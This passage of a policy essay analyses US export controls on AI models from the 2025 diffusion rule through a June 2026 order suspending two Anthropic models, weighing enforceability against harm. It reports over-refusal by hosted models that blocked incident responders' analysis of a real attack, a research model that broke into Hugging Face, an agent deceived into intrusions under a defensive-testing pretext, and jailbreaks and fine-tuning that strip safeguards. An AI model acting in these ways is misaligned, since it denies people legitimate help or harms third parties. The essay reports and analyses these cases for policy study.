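A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule controlling advanced chips and model weights. BIS is the successor to the Commerce office that had run the encryption controls. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justified the controls by the harm that better models could do. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

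Much of the rule concerned the chips used to train and run large models. According to the White House (2025), companies could sell chips freely to 18 close allies, while buyers in most other countries faced national caps unless they met security standards. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations.

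The control had wide exceptions, according to a client summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send closed weights almost anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule did not cover open weights, or any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much computing its training had taken.

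The last two exceptions had different reasons. BIS explained that the benefits of letting developers publish weights currently outweighed the risks, a judgement that officials could later revise. Weaker closed models were exempt because licensing a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. In 1996 President Clinton had exempted encryption from the law's rules on foreign availability. The 2025 rule instead made availability part of the definition of what it controlled, so each stronger open-weight release would have exempted the closed models weaker than it without any decision by officials.

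The rule also had a gap like the one that let Philip Karn export a textbook but not a diskette of its source code. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them to the whole world without one. Few companies would have used this route to avoid a licence, because they earn money from closed models by keeping the weights private, whereas the cryptographers who printed their source code wanted people to copy it.

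The rule extended BIS's controls to some weights that foreign developers had produced on chips made with American technology. The encryption controls had been narrower, although they did cover foreign products that contained a small amount of American encryption. But the rule's exception for open weights also applied to weights that foreign developers published.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The announcement did not claim that the controls were unenforceable and did not discuss model weights. BIS issued new guidance against the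 diversion of American chips alongside it. The administration could reject the rule for its side effects without asking whether it would have worked, so the withdrawal reveals little about enforceability.

The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it, so it remained legally in effect. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported the same in mid-2026. Officials therefore still had an unenforced control on weights available that June, when they wanted to restrict Anthropic's models. It would not have helped them, because it governed who could receive the weights and Anthropic was only answering requests.

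### The order to Anthropic

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were versions of the same system, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards meant to limit its use for tasks such as finding security flaws in software. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a smaller group.

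The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled the models that day for all customers, including Americans, and kept its other models running. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

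The government acted because it believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way to get a model past its safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

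Outsiders could not settle the matter because the letter was not public. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research. It also cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a similar worry, that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China. If that was the real concern, shutting down the public model was a very broad response.

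Everyone lost access because the order depended on nationality rather than location. An internet connection gives some indication of where a user is, but not of the user's nationality. Many requests also reached Anthropic from other companies' software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Anthropic might know which company had sent a request but not which employee had typed the question.

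Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners "on short notice". Banks routinely check their customers' identities, and an AI company given some months could do the same, though sign-ups would be slower and users would have less privacy. The total shutdown was therefore partly a result of the deadline. The encryption rule of January 2000 accepted simple checks on who was downloading, but the terms reported in June 2026 included nothing similar.

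The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by Semafor, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide. When the safeguards blocked a request, Anthropic sent it to an older model. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic also said that Commerce's AI testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the testers said this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline, although Anthropic had an interest in reporting the praise.

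The letter of 26 June is probably a better guide to future controls than the original order. It approved named organisations and covered everyone who worked for them, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. The encryption rules of 1998 had also favoured approved customers, such as banks, but those customers held copies that could leak. Approved users of Mythos 5 received no copy, though they could still share the model's answers or lend out their accounts.

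Other companies came under similar pressure. On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, though Gold reports that it objected to this becoming "the long-term default". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, wrote in August that other leading developers had reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process, but objected that this order had not followed one.

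### Services and files

The government could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic operated it. An operator can close an account, refuse a request or change the model for everyone at once. It can also keep records. Anthropic required Fable users' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for jailbreaks. An operator can also supervise changes to the model. Lawfare describes how OpenAI let customers adapt ChatGPT through its own interface, where it could prohibit some kinds of training material. A user who downloaded the weights of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, faced no such restriction.

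Published weights spread the way PGP did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer cannot control who has them or how people alter them. Their spread is also hard to track. An order like that of 12 June would have achieved almost nothing against a model whose weights were already online, because every downloaded copy would have kept working even if the developer had closed its own website.

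PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, but large AI models need far more hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a personal computer with 32 gigabytes. Running such a model takes expensive chips, and serving it to millions of people takes many of them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. Officials can count and stop chips more easily than files. But a criminal or a small intelligence service needs only a few running copies, and smaller models need much less hardware, so chip controls mostly restrict large-scale use.

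Hosting does not stop every determined user either. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent to break into about thirty organisations. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. Some of the intrusions succeeded, but the company's powers as operator allowed it to discover the campaign. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no operator would have been monitoring it. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights would also escape the operator's control, which is why the 2025 rule set security standards for storing them.

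Whether a model can be controlled later thus depends heavily on whether its developer makes it open at release, because a published model cannot be taken back. Developers decide this model by model. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) was tracking 96 models in September 2026, of which 51 per cent were open in some form. OpenAI had published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and then published another model in 2025. Meta had followed the open Llama with Muse Spark, which was still closed despite a promise to open it.

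### How long a control could delay others

If open-weight models soon match closed ones, a control on closed models only delays access to their capabilities. Edwards and Emberson, writing for the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, put the lag between them at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July that two leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

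Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 34 days after the order to Anthropic, and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment of the model by the UK institute and its American counterpart. In one test, models had to turn 41 recently discovered flaws in a web browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. Another test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

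| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack, on average | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A lag in months does not show how the gap varies by task. Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a weakly defended network from start to finish, which until recently only a few closed models could do, but it failed completely at the hardest part of the browser test. A control on the closed models would therefore have withheld a capability that open-weight models did not supply in July 2026. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and what a foreign customer could get from a hosted model was smaller than the table suggests.

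Four to seven months is a short delay by the standards of the encryption controls. In the earlier example of 10 units of harm a year for ten years, a four-month delay would prevent about 3 of the 100 units and a seven-month delay about 6, so *s* would be between 0.03 and 0.06. This calculation weights every month equally, but with security flaws the early months could matter more if defenders use them to repair the software that attackers would target. The order in which organisations regained Mythos 5 is consistent with this, since the first included those that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

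The lag also depends partly on the controls. The published estimates date from a period when foreigners could use most closed American models, and a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. If access to closed models helps open-weight developers catch up, restricting it would lengthen the lag, and tighter chip controls might too. Nobody has yet measured either effect well enough to estimate it in months.

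### Two readings of the encryption precedent

Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson from the 1990s, that export controls work poorly against software anyone can copy. They think open-weight models bring back this problem in a new form. They add that experts can move abroad and take their knowledge with them.

This is right about PGP and about determined users. It is less accurate about the mass-market limits, which American companies obeyed until the government lifted them. On the other reading of the precedent, a product that a known company sells to millions of people can be controlled, and a hosted model is easier to control than a web browser was. Pirated copies of strong software weakened the encryption limits. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but when it withdrew the model, there were no copies to pirate.

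But the June order controlled access to only one product, and other products might have had the same dangerous ability. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, anyone cut off from Fable 5 could have done the same work elsewhere, and the order would have had perfect compliance but an *s* close to zero. Encryption controls had a similar problem when a bank could buy from a Swiss supplier instead, but in June 2026 the alternative was another American company, which the same government could have ordered to stop. A control on hosted models therefore has to cover all the leading American developers to do much good, and even then it affects foreign developers only through their need for chips.

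A government can shut off a hosted model quickly, but customers who have seen it happen may choose a supplier beyond its reach. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to deny it. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The encryption controls had similarly led an Estonian firm to adopt a slogan about having no export restrictions.

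Open weights are the cheapest form of that insurance, since a customer who had downloaded a model on 11 June could still use it on 12 June. Microsoft (2026) made a related commercial argument in an August letter, saying that open weights protect customers from becoming locked in to one provider. Like the software companies of the 1990s, it linked its argument to America's position in the world market. This insurance is incomplete because China could forbid its companies to publish their next models. Existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

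Neither AI control ended because people had got around it. Officials dropped the 2025 rule because of its costs, before anyone could get around it, and lifted the 2026 order after saying they had reviewed the model and its safeguards. This only weakly supports the modest-harm explanation, because the 2026 order lasted less than three weeks, which gave customers little time to look for a way around it.

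### Weights as speech

A ban on publishing model weights would reopen the free-speech question that the encryption lawsuits left unsettled. The Bernstein opinion did not decide whether the First Amendment protects code that only a computer reads. Weights seem closer to such code than to source code, because a person cannot learn a model's method by reading trillions of numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and alter them, and the Sixth Circuit compared source code to musical scores, which most people cannot read either. A court that accepted the same comparison for weights would still weigh the government's reasons for the ban.

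Neither of the two American controls raised this question. The 2025 rule exempted published weights, and the 2026 order restricted a service whose owner did not want to publish its weights. Hoefer writes that the debates after the encryption suits settled that the government can control intangible code. Export rules still cover it, but none of the three suits produced a final ruling on whether the Constitution allows that.

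The June order was more open to challenge on ordinary statutory grounds. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet required a licence for every foreigner. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely, without giving them the code, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power.

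Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, which may have left a judge little to decide. New rules had interrupted the Karn and Bernstein cases in much the same way.

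## Whether a graver harm can justify a control that leaks

A court might accept a better-drafted version of the June order, but the order would still have to do enough good to justify its burdens. Critics who doubt that it would often cite the encryption controls. Corgea, a company that sells security software, makes the popular version of this argument in a blog post. It argues that determined adversaries in the 1990s built or bought strong encryption anyway, so the rules mostly handicapped American companies. Corgea predicts the same result for AI because attackers will ignore export licensing rules.

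The argument is that the encryption controls fell because nobody could enforce them, that nobody can enforce controls on AI models either, and that AI's greater danger therefore makes no difference. The history supports the first claim only in part, because American firms obeyed the mass-market limits until the government lifted them. Whether anyone can enforce AI controls depends on the control, and Corgea concedes in its post that a hosted model is easier to restrict than encryption was. The conclusion about danger is a claim about how enforceability and harm combine, which can be tested with the inequality *s* × *H* > *C*.

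### A small share and a share of zero

Suppose a control costs 10 units (*C* = 10). The table shows how much harm the control prevents for different values of *H*, the harm without it, and *s*, the share of that harm it prevents.

| Share prevented (*s*) | Harm prevented if *H* is 100 | Harm prevented if *H* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an *s* of 0.05, the control fails the test when the harm is 100 and passes easily when it is 1,000. With an *s* of 0.01, it only breaks even when the harm is 1,000. If *s* is zero, no harm is large enough to justify the control. The argument from unenforceability is therefore valid for a control that prevents nothing, but most of the evidence for it shows only that controls leak.

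These numbers are invented, but an *s* of 0.05 is plausible, because the lag of open-weight models implied an *s* of 0.03 to 0.06 for a control on closed models. The Commerce official William Reinsch also relied on preventing a small share of a large harm when he defended controls on biotoxins in 1999.

But the same arithmetic can justify almost any control. An official who puts *H* at 1,000,000 needs an *s* of only 0.00001, which no survey or test could distinguish from zero. The larger the claimed harm, the smaller the share needed to justify the control, and the harder that share is to check. Critics can fairly ask officials to say whom the control would stop, and for how long, before using the size of the harm to justify it.

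### What a delay is worth

A leaky control usually still causes some delay, and the National Research Council's panel saw the encryption controls this way in 1996. But to justify the control, the delay must hold back the people who would do the harm. Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* to show how it can hold back the wrong people. Well-funded attackers can steal an AI model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Volunteers who maintain free software, and small organisations with little money for security, often have none of these options.

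In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a good enough substitute for a restricted model, and defenders take 1.43 years, so the restriction gives attackers a period of advantage. When defenders find substitutes faster, the restriction gives them the advantage instead. In one of Commey's examples where defenders are much faster, publishing the model adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders' over a year.

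A developer can also give chosen defenders the model first, as Anthropic and the government did with Mythos 5. Commey derives the chance that these defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

*P* = *d* / (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*) × *t*))

Here *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, *a* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average (*d* = 2.5) and attackers about a year (*a* = 0.95). A one-year head start then succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, and a four-month one about half the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it forever would barely raise that figure.

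So a delay of a few months can help, but only if defenders move quickly. After a test of new OpenAI models in December 2026, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In July the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that tells government and infrastructure defenders about flaws found with AI. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired those flaws. Nobody has measured the real values of *d* and *a* in the formula either, and officials would need to know both before claiming that a control gives defenders useful time.

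### Whether danger tightens enforcement

The worked example raises *H* but holds *s* fixed, whereas governments try harder to stop what they fear more. Suppose doubling *C* to 20 also doubles *s* to 0.10. When *H* is 100, the control prevents 10 units of harm, which is still less than *C*. When *H* is 1,000, it prevents 100 units, and its net benefit rises from 40 to 80. A more serious harm can therefore justify spending on enforcement that would have been wasteful for encryption.

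Chip controls show some of this effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In 2026 it charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send restricted chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*. He pleaded not guilty. By comparison, Reinsch guessed in 1999 that his department had brought fewer than ten encryption cases. But prosecutions measure effort, and nobody can calculate *s* from them without knowing how many chips got through.

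Cooperation from other governments would matter more, especially from China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open weights. A Chinese rule could stop those companies from publishing weights, which an American rule cannot do. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that Washington and Beijing had both signalled limits on such models. Chinese officials had met technology companies to discuss export bans on the country's best models, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the state of AI a "tipping point" and hoped for a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

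It is less clear that fear of catastrophe is producing this cooperation. Uren describes the expected American measures as a way to protect investment in American models, and Business Standard leaves open whether economic nationalism or security is driving both governments. Controls that protect an industry may end when the industry's interests change. Governments may also agree to controls and then barely apply them, as some Wassenaar members did with the limits of 1998.

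Courts may give more weight to a graver danger, but only if the government can prove it. Fear alone did not revive the encryption controls after 11 September 2001, when nothing tied encryption to the attacks. A greater danger is likely to raise *s* only when evidence connects it to the technology being controlled.

### When one copy is enough

Some harms push *s* the other way. If 100 groups would use a model to cause the same catastrophe and a control keeps the model from 95 of them, the control's benefit depends on how likely each group would be to succeed with the model.

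| Chance that a group with the model succeeds | Chance of catastrophe without the control | Chance with the control | Share prevented (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 5% | 0.92 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 41% | 0.59 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 97% | 0.03 |

The control stops the same 95 groups in every row of the table. It works very well when even a group with the model will probably fail, but hardly at all when any competent group can succeed. A model that makes catastrophe easier to cause corresponds to a lower row, so *s* falls as the danger from each user grows. This is the best reason to doubt that a graver harm justifies a leaky control.

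Even so, the control in the last row could still pass the test. With an *H* of 1,000, it prevents about 31 units of harm, about three times the original cost of 10. But the calculation assumes that the five groups keep the model to themselves. If one of them posts the weights online, the other 95 can get them too, and the control has only delayed them. The groups' chances may not be independent either. If all of them would fail for the same reason, such as a laboratory step that nobody can get right, the catastrophe is less likely in every row.

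### What defenders lose

The worked example also holds *C* at 10 while *H* rises tenfold. This is doubtful for cyberattacks, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Suppose that keeping the model from defenders does a tenth as much harm as the model could do. Then *C* is 100 when *H* is 1,000, and a control with an *s* of 0.05 fails again. It fails at any level of harm, because *H* cancels out of the inequality.

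Commey describes a July 2026 case in which an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The response team asked hosted commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals occur or how long it takes to get an exception. According to OpenAI's investigation, the intruder was mainly OpenAI's own research model, running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so a control on published weights would not have applied to it.

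In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others made a similar case about defence in a joint statement, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Several of the signatories profit from open models or from the chips that run them. Just Security, a website on security law, makes a separate argument that export controls would force developers of open models to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about foreign risks.

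Commey also compared policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently restricted access came out best in 18 per cent of them. That share rose from 2.5 per cent in the quarter of combinations with the least misuse by casual attackers to 38 per cent in the quarter with the most. It was 25 per cent in the quarter where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes, and 13 per cent in the quarter where they were fastest. Both effects fit the inequality, since misuse raises *H* and quick substitutes lower *s*. The percentages themselves mean little, because they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions.

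For biological weapons, *C* may not rise with *H* in the same way. Most hospitals and vaccine makers do not need a model that can guide a beginner through building a virus, so withholding that ability would hinder defenders much less than withholding the ability to find software flaws. Biologists who work on dangerous pathogens would lose some useful help, but a developer could approve them individually.

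### How grave the AI harms look

The evidence on cyberattacks grew quickly in 2026. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In December AISI announced the results of a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models had to take control of part of a simulated company network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

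A typical successful run by the newer model cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test network had automated protection on its computers but no people watching for intruders, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

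The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do with stolen or published weights. They are much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer of a hosted service could do. OpenAI had not published either model's weights, so in December 2026 the most alarming evidence of *H* came from models that OpenAI could still withdraw.

Attacks outside the laboratory have been less dramatic. The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that the campaigns observed so far had exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. AI had made such attacks cheaper and more numerous, but it had not yet enabled attackers to break into well-maintained systems.

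The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which people with little laboratory experience tried five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some of them had access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The trial found no significant benefit from these mid-2025 models. This result does not rule out a modest benefit, and it cannot show what later models would add.

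*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, on tasks that needed only a computer, novices with access to models had an accuracy of over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for those with ordinary internet access. The models made no clear difference on a virology test in which both groups received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the advantage came from finding the right information. Hands-on skill may therefore still be the obstacle, but it is a weak basis for policy because the next trial could find that newer models help with that too.

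Much AI-assisted crime resembles the harm the NSA feared from encryption, because it grows with the number of users and no single copy matters much. A control on such crime can have a high *s* even if skilled attackers get around it, just as the export limits kept strong encryption out of ordinary browsers while PGP spread freely. Safeguards on a published model can work the same way. Gomes cites a finding by the UK institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove the safeguards in minutes, but many casual users will never try.

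An engineered virus could kill people on every continent before anyone identified its maker, whereas encryption only hid harmful acts, and investigators often got the evidence another way. To prevent such a pandemic, a control has to stop even the last few determined groups, which the encryption controls never did. The potential *H* is enormous, but neither trial shows how much a published model would add to the danger.

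### Which controls the argument reaches

| Control | How it leaks | Force of the argument from unenforceability |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone can copy them, and foreign developers publish their own | Nearly complete after publication |
| Algorithms and training methods | Researchers publish papers and change employers | Strong |
| Hosted access | Users open false accounts or turn to rival services, and thieves may copy the weights | Weak while few companies offer the capability |
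| Advanced chips | Smugglers sell them, foreign companies rent them out, and newer models need fewer of them | Partial |

Published weights are the closest match to PGP, because nobody can recall the copies. A government could still forbid an American developer to publish them, and the developer would probably obey. How much that rule helped would depend on whether foreign developers published equally good models.

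The evidence that people use foreign substitutes is better for AI models than it was for encryption in 1999. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The figure overstates the Chinese share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, but it shows that many people would switch if American developers stopped publishing their models. The argument against controls is stronger still for algorithms, because a government would have to restrain researchers as well as files, and the courts in the encryption cases were most sympathetic to researchers' own publications.

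The argument mostly does not apply to hosted access, because the developer keeps powers over its own service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints even though developers lose control of what they publish. A hosted service is one such chokepoint, although the June 2026 directive showed how much harm closing one badly can do.

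Chips are harder to copy than weights. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so a small group could download the model but be unable to run it. But chip controls can leak too, even without smuggling. The Straits Times reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Moonshot had not responded.

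A limit on computing power also weakens with age, as a fixed key length did. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a buyer could do with eight smuggled chips what took 64 two years earlier. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, argues that policymakers overrate the long-term value of chip controls and should concentrate on the cloud services and interfaces through which people use AI. Gomes would instead build checks into the chips themselves, so that they could report large training runs or stop working without a renewed licence. Most chips already in use would lack these checks and would keep running for years.
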